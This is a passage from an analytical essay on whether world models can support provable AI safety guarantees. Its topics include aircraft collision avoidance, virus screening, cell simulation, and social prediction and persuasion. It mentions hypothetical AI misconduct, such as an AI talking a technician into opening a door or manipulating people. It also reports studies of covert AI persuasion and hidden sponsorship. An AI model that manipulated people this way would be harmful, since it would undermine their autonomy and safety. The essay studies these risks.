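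The theorem assumes that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above and that the other plane keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set acceleration. Aerodynamics hardly matters here, and the assumption about the pilot is the most doubtful. For an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the design assumes a response within five seconds and an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. From level flight, the plane needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, including the delay. If the aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet per second and the pilot hesitates for five more seconds, the warning has to come when they are almost a mile farther apart.

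Jeannin and colleagues checked the 648 billion combinations of conditions stored in the table, which took a cluster of computers about eight days. They counted a counterexample whenever the table's advice failed the proven condition but other advice would have passed. Under the strictest condition, which requires each instruction to be safe even if it never changes, they found about 15 billion counterexamples among 196 billion states. Many were harmless, because ACAS X is designed to wait before disturbing a pilot. They then proved a looser condition that allows a later instruction to correct an earlier one. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react.

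Some of the counterexamples to the strict condition were alarming, though. In one, the pilot's plane is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending. Without an instruction from ACAS X, it would pass more than 500 feet above the other plane. ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb. The plane levels off after rising about 70 feet, just as the other descends to 100 feet above the first plane's starting altitude. Unless a further instruction arrives in time, they pass about 30 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X team had found this behaviour independently in simulations and was already correcting it.

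This is formal modelling at its most useful, and the assumptions were clear enough for engineers to debate. But it doesn't guarantee that the actual system is safe, because the check assumed perfect sensors and covered only the points stored in the table, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them. The proof also took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), whose own method derives the safe region automatically.

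### Neural networks at the controls

A proof of this kind can also cover a neural network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a proven *control envelope*, a rule that lists which actions are safe in each state. They then prove that the network always outputs a listed action, so the envelope's guarantee, which has no time limit, also holds for the network. Most tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings give guarantees for seconds of operation. Teuber and colleagues proved a collision-avoidance network safe in some scenarios and mapped every region where it was unsafe in others.

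Someone has to write the envelope, and for most machines nobody has. Researchers have also verified controllers directly against equations of motion. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, handled the most variables. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a drone's controller and its certificate together in under ten minutes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) added wind.

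| Work | System | State variables | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | Aeroplane | 12 | Reaches its goals and avoids unsafe states, over a fixed number of time steps |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone | 10 | Different flight paths converge for as long as they stay in the verified region |
| *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions* | Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Settles close to its target despite bounded wind |

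In the last example, the wind accelerates the drone sideways by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, about 0.03% of gravity. A real gust would immediately exceed that limit. The verified region also extends only 30 centimetres up and down. Convergence, the property in the middle row, is the opposite of chaos. It is valuable because errors in the starting position shrink towards zero. But the certificate doesn't itself show that the drone stays in the region.

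The other limit is the number of state variables, n. Harapanahalli and colleagues check a region by testing 2ⁿ matrices. Ten variables require 1,024 tests, which a graphics processor does easily. The 27 variables of the New England grid model would require 134 million, and 100 variables about 10³⁰. Other methods also require computation that grows exponentially. Most of those that learn safety certificates also assume full knowledge of the system, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026).

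### What no algorithm can decide

Hybrid systems mix smooth change with sudden switches. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system will ever reach a bad state, however much computing power is available. This is because even simple hybrid systems can imitate a computer. A variable can store the whole number n as the value 2⁻ⁿ, so halving the variable adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters and some switching rules are enough to run any program. An algorithm that always predicted whether the system reaches a given state could therefore predict whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

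This matters less in practice than it sounds, because the construction needs infinitely precise variables, which no machine has. It also rules out only a method that always gives an answer, and a verifier can stop without one. Tools therefore compute a set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If the set contains no bad state, the system is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. For many kinds of system confined to a bounded region, ever finer approximations will eventually prove safety if the system is safe with some margin, but this may take far too long.

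How much the approximation loses can depend on how a formula is written. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example in which a proof requires that a certain quantity not be positive. A standard calculation with ranges puts it between −5.75 and 1.5, so the proof fails. Rearranging the same expression narrows the range to between −5 and 0, and the proof succeeds.

Even decidable problems can take too long to solve. In principle, a computer could have derived the usable form of Jeannin and colleagues' safety condition, but with 18 variables it wouldn't have finished in a reasonable time, so they built the formula by hand and had the prover check it. Envelopes also help. Teuber and colleagues show that once someone has proved an envelope, it is decidable whether a network of the most common type obeys it.

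Chaos is a problem here too, because a set that must contain every possible state grows as fast as the errors do. After a few weeks of simulated weather, the set contains almost every kind of weather. The successful proofs are therefore about machines that engineers designed to be stable, and they treat the weather as an outside disturbance with a stated limit. The grid dispatcher could be verified this way without forecasting the cold spell. But somebody would have to state how cold it can get and how many gas plants can freeze on the same night, and the laws of physics alone don't determine either number.

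## Can living systems be modelled well enough?

Engineers make a machine easier to verify by designing it to be stable, but nobody designed the human body or has a complete list of its parts. Andrew Dickson's main biological example is a machine that synthesises DNA. He argues that to guarantee the machine never makes a dangerous virus, we would have to predict what a new virus does to a person. The only precise way to do that is to simulate the virus and an entire body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years.

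Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this much detail is necessary only for questions like how often one patient will cough. For safety, she argues, it is enough to show that the virus can't get into human cells. Her test models whether any protein encoded by the virus's genes could let it in by interacting with any protein on the surface of human cells. This requires modelling a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres instead of a body. The test rejects a virus if any pair of proteins might let it in, even if the virus has been modified to carry useful genes into a patient's cells.

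### Is the one-sided test sound?

Ammann is right about the logic. Viruses multiply only inside cells, so a virus that can't enter human cells can't infect anyone, however little we know about fevers or immune systems. But something that can't enter human cells can still be harmful. Many bacteria multiply outside cells and cause disease through toxins. The foot-and-mouth virus rarely infects people, but an outbreak can force a country to slaughter millions of animals. A specification that covers these harms needs other tests, each with its own model.

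Even for viruses that infect people, the model of the cell membrane has to include surface sugars as well as surface proteins, because influenza viruses attach to the sugars. The proteins also differ between tissues and between people.

Viruses also mutate, and many human epidemics began with animal viruses that adapted to people. A certificate for one sequence doesn't cover its descendants. A genome of 10,000 letters has 30,000 variants that differ in one letter, about 450 million that differ in two, and 4.5 trillion in three. A proof would have to cover these variants as a group, because no laboratory or computer could check them all one by one.

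The test also depends on how accurately a program can predict whether two molecules interact. Suppose a virus has 20 proteins and human cells have 3,000 surface proteins, which makes 60,000 pairs. If the program wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a harmless virus will set off six false alarms on average, and about one harmless virus in 400 will pass. For 90 percent of harmless viruses to pass, the program can wrongly flag at most about one harmless pair in 570,000. Its developers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of an interaction, but then the program will miss more real interactions.

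Ammann gives no figure for how many dangerous viruses the test would miss, and nobody appears to have measured one for the whole procedure. Testing could not establish a very low figure, because virologists know of only a few hundred virus species that infect people. If a program caught all of 300 such species, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of viruses like them. Even that figure might not hold if an AI's designs were unlike known viruses, or if the developers had trained the program on the same species. A one-in-a-million guarantee would need a proven bound on the physics of the interaction, so the test is sound in principle but does not yet have a sound implementation.

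Ammann thinks that flagging everything that might bind to a human cell would block too many useful drugs, so she adds a second stage, in which researchers look for an antibody that neutralises each flagged protein. Machines would block a flagged sequence only if no such antibody exists. Clinics could produce the antibodies on the spot, and a network would monitor the environment for the flagged sequences. She calls the result a "civilisational immune system" and says it is beyond current capabilities.

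This would make the test more useful but much less simple. Once a machine is allowed to produce a sequence that can enter human cells, safety depends on whether the antibody works inside a patient and arrives in time, which are questions about the body that the first stage avoided.

### Simulating a whole cell

Dickson supports his argument with a 2022 simulation that covered only 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. Mechanistic models, which calculate a cell's behaviour from its molecules and reactions, have advanced since then, but they still rely heavily on measurements.

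*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi et al., 2012) presented the first model to include every gene of known function in an organism, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. The model divides the cell into 28 processes and represents each with whatever mathematics suits it. The processes run separately for one simulated second, then exchange results through shared variables such as the number of copies of each protein. This assumes that they hardly affect each other within a second. The model needed more than 1,900 measured parameters from over 900 publications, and much of the data came from other species because *M. genitalium* is hard to experiment on.

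Karr and colleagues tested the simulation by deleting one gene at a time and predicting whether the cell would survive. They were right for 79 percent of genes. But earlier experiments had found that 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes, also 79 percent, were apparently essential. Calling every gene essential would have been right about as often, although it would never have identified a gene the cell can live without.

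They also measured how fast 12 strains with a missing gene grew, and two-thirds of the predictions were consistent with the measurements. In two of the failures, the model had used reaction rates from distantly related species, and the rates that made its predictions fit were similar to those measured in closer relatives. Finding errors this way is useful for discovering biology, but it is less reassuring for a verifier, because nobody knew which parameters were wrong until experiments contradicted the predictions.

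The most complete simulation so far is of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers cut down to fewer than 500 genes. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-dimensional simulation of its entire life cycle, from copying its DNA to dividing. The model reproduced the measured lifetimes of the cell's RNA messages and its number of ribosomes, which make proteins. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, which lasts about 105 minutes. Each run took six days on two graphics processors, one for the DNA and one for everything else.

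This agreement comes partly from measurements used to build the simulation. Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain the simulated cell's growth, and they repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. A follow-up, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, sets the speed of DNA copying at 100 letters per second, based on measurements in a related species.

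Sometimes a simulation matches experiment only because of how the modellers set it up. In real JCVI-syn3A cells, the DNA spreads through the whole interior. Earlier models showed this too, but *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* points out that they left out most of the cell's proteins. The modellers placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them and fitted the DNA into the remaining space, so the DNA had to fill the cell.

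Even in this minimal organism, 91 of the 452 protein-coding genes have no annotated function, according to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, which describes a more detailed model of the same bacterium. A simulation can get the timing of division right even when the functions of a fifth of the proteins are unknown, but a sound model has to allow for everything those proteins might do.

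The simulation runs about 80 times slower than the real cell, and a human cell is far more complicated, so Dickson's simulated body remains a long way off. Ammann's test requires a limit on how unfamiliar molecules can behave, not a simulated body. Whole-cell models that depend on measurements of familiar molecules don't provide that limit.

### Learning how cells respond

Another approach is to train a neural network on experimental data without modelling the mechanisms. Researchers switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. A network that predicted these changes well could replace many experiments.

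*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of cells. In one dataset, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. Every model had a substantially larger error than a baseline that just adds the individual effects of the two genes.

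Adding the separate effects of two genes gives the wrong answer when the genes interact. The deep networks were no better at finding these interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. For safety, the worst interactions to miss are those in which two genes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The networks rarely predicted such interactions, and correct predictions of them were even rarer.

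Another weakness of the error measure for this purpose is that it can favour a model with one large error over a model with many small ones. It squares the error for each of the 1,000 most active genes, adds the squares and takes the square root. Suppose one model is exactly right about 999 genes and off by 5 on the last, on a scale where each unit is a doubling. It has missed a 32-fold change, but its total error is only 5. A second model that is off by 0.2 on every gene, or about 15 percent, has a total error of 6.3. The first model scores better, even if the gene it got wrong is the one that kills the cell.

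The Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual competition run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had similar trouble. In 2025, entrants predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells, using data from about 300,000 cells and 300 genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes. The scoring didn't penalise this, so the leading teams focused on the other two metrics. One of these measured whether a model could tell the effects of different genes apart, and a team found that exaggerating all its predictions raised its score.

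The 2026 task was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants had to predict responses in six cell lines, three of them reserved for the final, after seeing only untreated cells of each line. The ranking combined six metrics. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399 and that all of the top seven teams used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina credits its win to its own collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines.

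This is progress, because the 2025 contest provided training data from the same kind of cell. The result also agrees with the earlier comparison, in which only a linear model pretrained on perturbation experiments in a different cell line consistently beat the other methods. Measuring more kinds of cells seems to help more than using a more sophisticated network. But the winning score only ranks the entries and gives no upper limit on the error for any particular gene.

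Researchers still dispute whether large pretrained models generally beat simple baselines. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that some newer metrics favour the pretrained models and argues that the metric should depend on the intended use. More data may not settle the dispute, because many current techniques capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. Cellular Intelligence, a biotechnology company, studied more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. It reported that such measurement noise limits performance and that adding more cells may not make up for it.

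### Epidemics and ecosystems

Models of whole populations can be much simpler than models of cells. The most important number in an epidemic is R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is never more than 0.9, one case leads on average to at most 0.9 further cases, then 0.81, and so on. The expected total, including the first case, is at most

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 10.

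The probability of an outbreak with 1,000 or more cases is therefore at most 1 percent, since otherwise the average would exceed 10. This holds even if a few people infect many others and most infect nobody. The modeller needs only a reliable upper limit on R, not a theory of how the virus works.

A small error in that limit can make a large difference. If R starts at 1.1 instead, and falls only because people become immune, the standard model predicts that an epidemic that takes hold will infect about 18 percent of the population, or about 176,000 people in a city of a million. Nobody knows R in advance for a new pathogen, and R also depends on how people respond to the outbreak.

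Ecosystem models have the same weakness. In 1976 the ecologist Robert May drew attention to an equation for a population that breeds once a year,

x′ = r · x · (1 − x),

where x is this year's population as a fraction of some maximum, x′ is next year's and r measures how fast the population grows. At r = 3.9 the population fluctuates chaotically and nobody can forecast it far ahead. We can still prove that once it is between 9.5 and 97.5 percent of the maximum, it stays there. At r = 4 the lower limit disappears, and the population can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An error of less than 3 percent in one parameter is enough to lose a guarantee against near-extinction.

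Ecosystems contain links that a modeller may leave out. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to control beetles in sugar cane. A model of only toads and beetles would have missed the main damage, which was to native predators that ate the poisonous toads.

### Bounds that need little biology

Some biological claims already have usable bounds. For example, food manufacturers heat canned food to kill the spores that cause botulism. At 121 degrees Celsius, about 0.2 minutes kills 90 percent of them, so heating for 12 times as long, roughly two and a half minutes, should leave at most one in a trillion alive. Survival that rare is too low to measure directly, so the figure comes from extending a straight line far beyond the measurements, but a century of experience with canned food supports it. The bound is usable because the manufacturer controls the temperature and the time, and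 because heating the food for longer than necessary is safe.

Modellers can bound the size of an outbreak when a well-studied disease reaches a population with high, measured immunity. They can't yet put a comparable bound on the harm from a new virus, the side effects of an untested drug or the damage a released organism might do to an ecosystem. In each case, the danger may come from an interaction that nobody has measured.

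Physical separation avoids most of these unknowns. Dalrymple mentioned positive-pressure buildings, as well as air gaps and masks, in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Air leaks out of these buildings, which keeps contaminated air from drifting in. A filter works the same way on a particle whatever genes the particle carries. The common HEPA standard requires a filter to stop at least 99.97 percent of particles of about 0.3 micrometres, roughly the hardest size to catch.

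Suppose a million particles a day reach the filter on a laboratory's exhaust, and assume as a worst case that any one of them could start an epidemic. One filter lets up to 300 through. Two in a row let through an average of at most 0.09 a day, and three at most 0.000027, or about one particle in a hundred years. The only fact about the pathogen this calculation requires is the size of the particles that carry it. It also assumes that the filters don't share a fault, such as a badly fitted frame, and that nothing leaves the laboratory by another route.

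In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England. Investigators concluded that it most likely got out through leaking drains, which the organisations on the site had not repaired because they couldn't agree on who should pay.

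## Can people and institutions be modelled well enough?

A modeller trying to predict the leak at Pirbright would have had to foresee that several organisations would keep arguing about a repair bill while the drains leaked. Many of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe also depend on human decisions. An AI might talk a technician into opening a door, set off panic selling in a market, help a faction seize a government or mislead an army during a crisis. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Even a perfect model of the satellites and missiles would have left out Petrov's decision, which mattered most that night.

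### Predicting how a life will go

In 2017 the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge gave researchers data on 4,242 American families who had a child around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables per family, from interviews, tests and home visits up to the child's ninth year. For half of the families, the researchers also saw six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades, material hardship and eviction. They had to predict these outcomes for other families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) compared the predictions of all 160 teams.

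A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they were perfect. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score uses squared errors, 0.2 means the typical error was only 11 percent smaller than with guessing the average, and 0.05 means it was less than 3 percent smaller. A simple baseline with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

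For safety, the pattern of the errors is more worrying than the scores. The models predicted well for families who were not evicted but mostly missed evictions, the rarer and harmful event. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, even though the teams used very different techniques. Agreement between several groups' models of a society may therefore only mean that the models all lack the same information.

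Salganik and colleagues warn that their result concerns six outcomes in one study, and that predictability may differ elsewhere. A safety bound also doesn't require predicting which families will be evicted. The number of evictions in a city could be fairly steady even if nobody can predict individual cases.

### Simulated people

Researchers now use language models to simulate how people would answer a survey or behave in an experiment. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

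Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, object that the data aren't public and that outsiders can't tell how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. They set a harder test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. Their "digital twins" were language models that had each been given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They compared these twins with models that knew less:

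| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that a twin's answers were off by about a quarter of the scale on average, or 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Nearly all of that accuracy came from predicting how people in general answer. The twins' average answer was off by about 0.35 standard deviations, so it was slightly less informative than the average answer of ten real people. Creating more twins wouldn't help because they share the error. The twins also differed from each other less than real people do, and for safety verification it is more dangerous to underestimate variation than to overestimate it.

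Language models do better at predicting the average result of an experiment. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for experiments published after the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated their size, which the correlation doesn't reveal because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. Overestimating is the safer mistake if the effect is a harm, but a bound has to exceed the largest real effect, and a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee that.

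GPT-4 is now several generations old, and training on data from experiments can improve a model's predictions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and improved its predictions for new studies by 36 percent. Predicting the size of effects is still a problem. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) repeated a survey experiment on how people judge accuracy. Several models got the direction of the effects right, but the size varied from model to model.

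The most ambitious simulation of individual choices is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025 and trained on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly every experiment, and it also predicted choices well in some tasks whose story or structure the researchers had changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that such models are unreliable when a scenario is too far from their training data. Its evidence includes questions that were reworded slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. After the rewording, the models' answers, including Centaur's, differed from people's.

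That is a serious weakness in a safety model, because an AI that talks to people can choose its wording. Better training may well reduce this weakness. But people also adjust to the system whose safety the model is supposed to establish, which would be a problem even for a model that predicted every past experiment perfectly.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted to data under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the policy to be. Suppose that unemployment follows

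u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in percent. For decades inflation has varied randomly around 2 percent, so people expect 2. An economist who looks at the data finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that believes the economist raises inflation to 6 percent, hoping to bring unemployment down to 3. It works until people come to expect 6 percent. Then unemployment returns to 5, and inflation is still 6.

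The economist's relation fitted every year on record but was wrong about the effect of a new policy, which was what the government wanted to know. More data from the old policy would have made the economist more confident without correcting the error.

A safety proof has the same problem because putting an AI in charge is a change of policy. Suppose engineers model the harm from blackouts using data from years when people ran the grid and blackouts were fairly common. The AI then takes over and makes blackouts rare, so hospitals and factories stop maintaining their backup generators. The proven limit on the number of blackouts may still hold, but each blackout now kills more people than the model predicts.

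Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. A modeller who knew what hospitals pay for generators and how much they fear a blackout could predict that the hospitals would let the generators decay. Economists disagree about how often they can find such stable foundations. The remedy is even less reliable for an AI that talks to people, because the AI might change what they want.

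### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can also respond to a prediction itself. If a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers fill it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020 and worked out its mathematics. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when someone publishes or uses a model θ. The model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit the data it produces any better:

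θ* = argmin over θ of E[ loss(z, θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ*).

Developers could keep retraining a stable model on the latest data and get the same model back each time. But a different model might have produced data that are easier to predict, so the stable model isn't necessarily the best one they could have published.

Suppose a grid operator publishes a forecast f of tomorrow's peak demand in megawatts, and customers use less electricity when the forecast is high. Each day the operator sets the new forecast to the demand that resulted from the last one. The table begins with a forecast of 1,100 megawatts.

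| Peak demand after a forecast of f | Stable forecast | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 − 0.5f | 1,000 | 950, 1,025, 987.5, 1,006.25, … |
| 2,200 − 1.2f | 1,000 | 880, 1,144, 827, 1,207, … |
| 900 if f is above 1,000, otherwise 1,100 | None | 900, 1,100, 900, 1,100, … |

With a mild response, the forecasts converge on 1,000. With a stronger one, a forecast of 1,000 would still come true, but each retraining moves the forecast further from it. In the last row, large factories shut down whenever the forecast is above 1,000, so every possible forecast is wrong. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Here, that means a one-megawatt change in the forecast must change demand by less than one megawatt.

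A predicted range can be correct even when every single-number prediction would be wrong. In the last row, demand is between 900 and 1,100 megawatts whatever the operator publishes, so performative effects don't rule out a sound model. But the range has to cover people's reactions to everything the AI and its operators might announce, including the certificate. For example, hospitals might get rid of their generators as soon as they hear that the grid is provably reliable.

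A stable forecast can also cause a disaster. If a respected model predicts that a bank will collapse, depositors withdraw their money and the bank collapses. If the model predicts that the bank will survive, it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open.

### Averages and shared influences

One reply, which Ammann relies on in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model often doesn't need to represent individuals because their differences average out. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they decide independently how much to use, their total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt, or 0.1 percent.

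Averaging fails quickly once people share an influence. If the correlation between any two households is just 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a survey, the standard deviation of total demand rises to about 100 megawatts, and it would stay close to 10 percent of demand however many households joined. Weather and television schedules already have this effect, and grid operators have long experience with both. An AI that advises all of the households would be a new shared influence, and operators would have no such experience with it.

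In other cases, individual differences don't average out. Petrov was one man, and a few dozen people decide whether a country goes to war. Financial markets have millions of participants, but they watch the same prices, and many of them are now programs that react to each other.

### Letting people do anything

Instead of predicting what people will do, a modeller can also assume they might do anything they are able to do. The proof then has to hold even for the worst choices they could make, as it does for the worst weather. This approach is sound and needs no psychology, but it needs some physical limit on what people can do.

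Suppose a human operator can override the grid dispatcher, but the equipment prevents any override from cutting supply by more than 100 megawatts in five minutes. With 800 megawatts of batteries instead of 700, the grid can absorb the largest possible cut, so the blackout proof doesn't need a model of the operator's mind. The proof works even if the operator is drunk, malicious or under the AI's influence, provided that the verifier can show that the batteries are full again at the start of each interval.

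Allowing for everything that customers could do is much harder. A British household with a 100-ampere supply can draw up to 23 kilowatts, so a million households could in principle demand 23,000 megawatts instead of the 1,000 they normally use. No grid keeps that much in reserve. To get a usable certificate, the modeller has to assume that the households won't all turn everything on at once, which is again a claim about behaviour.

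Institutions sometimes set the limit instead. American stock exchanges halt trading for the rest of the day if the main share index falls by 20 percent, whatever traders believe or want. A model can treat such a rule as a bound on one day's losses on the exchange, though not on what happens when trading resumes. But people run the institutions. In March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled within hours on the London Metal Exchange, and the exchange cancelled billions of dollars of trades that buyers and sellers had agreed. A model that assumed completed trades stand would have been wrong that day, though right on almost every other day. A modeller who doesn't want to rely on such rules must model what officials could do with their powers, including changing the rules.

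### What the persuasion experiments can bound

The natural limit for a system that talks would be a maximum on how far a conversation can shift people's views, but experimenters have measured the average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and human experts try to change people's views on British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

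Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about elections a year away, but less so about irreversible decisions that people make right after the conversation. In a separate experiment, the AI increased charity donations, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

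Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more everyday situation. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over outside them.

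This seems to me fairly reassuring as a forecast of how much today's chatbots will change politics, but it is much less useful as a bound on their influence. A modeller who had seen only the eight weeks of quiet argument would have underestimated the effect of the open conversation by a factor of about twenty. Hidden persuasion can also work well when people care less about the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose a free e-book with a chatbot's help and secretly made a fifth of the catalogue sponsored. More than half picked a sponsored book even when they had been warned, and 40.7 percent did when the chatbot concealed its aim.

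Averages also hide rare extreme behaviour. Even if none of 3,160 people had done anything dangerous after talking to a chatbot, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about one in a thousand, or a thousand people among a million users. That limit would apply only to conversations like those in the experiment, not to what a more capable system might say.

### Certifying a system that talks

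If no experiment supplies a limit, the cautious modeller has to allow any response to any message. Let R be the set of everything the reader could do. The worst harm that can follow a message m is then

max { harm(r) : r ∈ R }.

The message doesn't appear in this expression, so a weather report and a blackmail letter get the same bound, and the verifier either approves both or rejects both. Counting only the harm the AI adds doesn't help, because the model allows a world in which the reader would have done nothing dangerous if the AI had sent no message.

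Taken literally, this also rules out systems that hardly communicate at all, such as an AI that can only give the one correct answer or refuse. If a reader might do anything, they might respond to a refusal by starting a war. People don't worry about this because they assume a bare refusal can't persuade a sane person to start one. That is very reasonable, but it is still an assumption about human psychology, and it gets harder to defend as the messages get longer.

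A verifier can still certify the messages themselves. It could prove that a chatbot for pharmacists never states a dose outside an approved list, which would be useful even though it doesn't cover what a patient does with the medicine. It could also enforce limits on how long messages are and how fast they are sent. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so such a limit removes the AI's advantage over people but leaves most of its influence.

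Requiring an AI to tell the truth seems to be a stronger restriction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that language models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that telling them to give only accurate information made them far less effective at raising it. Such an instruction doesn't prove that what they say is true, however, and proving that everything a general chatbot says is true would require a model of everything it might talk about. A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. Ammann leaves chatbots out of her proposal for reasons like these.

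The remaining option is to limit what a persuaded person can do. Armed forces do this with nuclear missiles by requiring two officers to turn their keys at the same time. If an AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading each officer, and the chances were independent, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of persuading both. But the chances would not be independent if the same AI could write to both officers, because they have had the same training and are likely to find the same arguments convincing.

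## What happens when a capable AI searches a flawed model for plans?

A model can be good enough for forecasting and still be dangerous to plan with. A forecaster uses it to predict one future, while a planner uses it to score a huge number of possible plans and then carries out the one that scores best. If the model gives a few bad plans high scores, the forecaster may never come across them, but the planner is likely to choose one.

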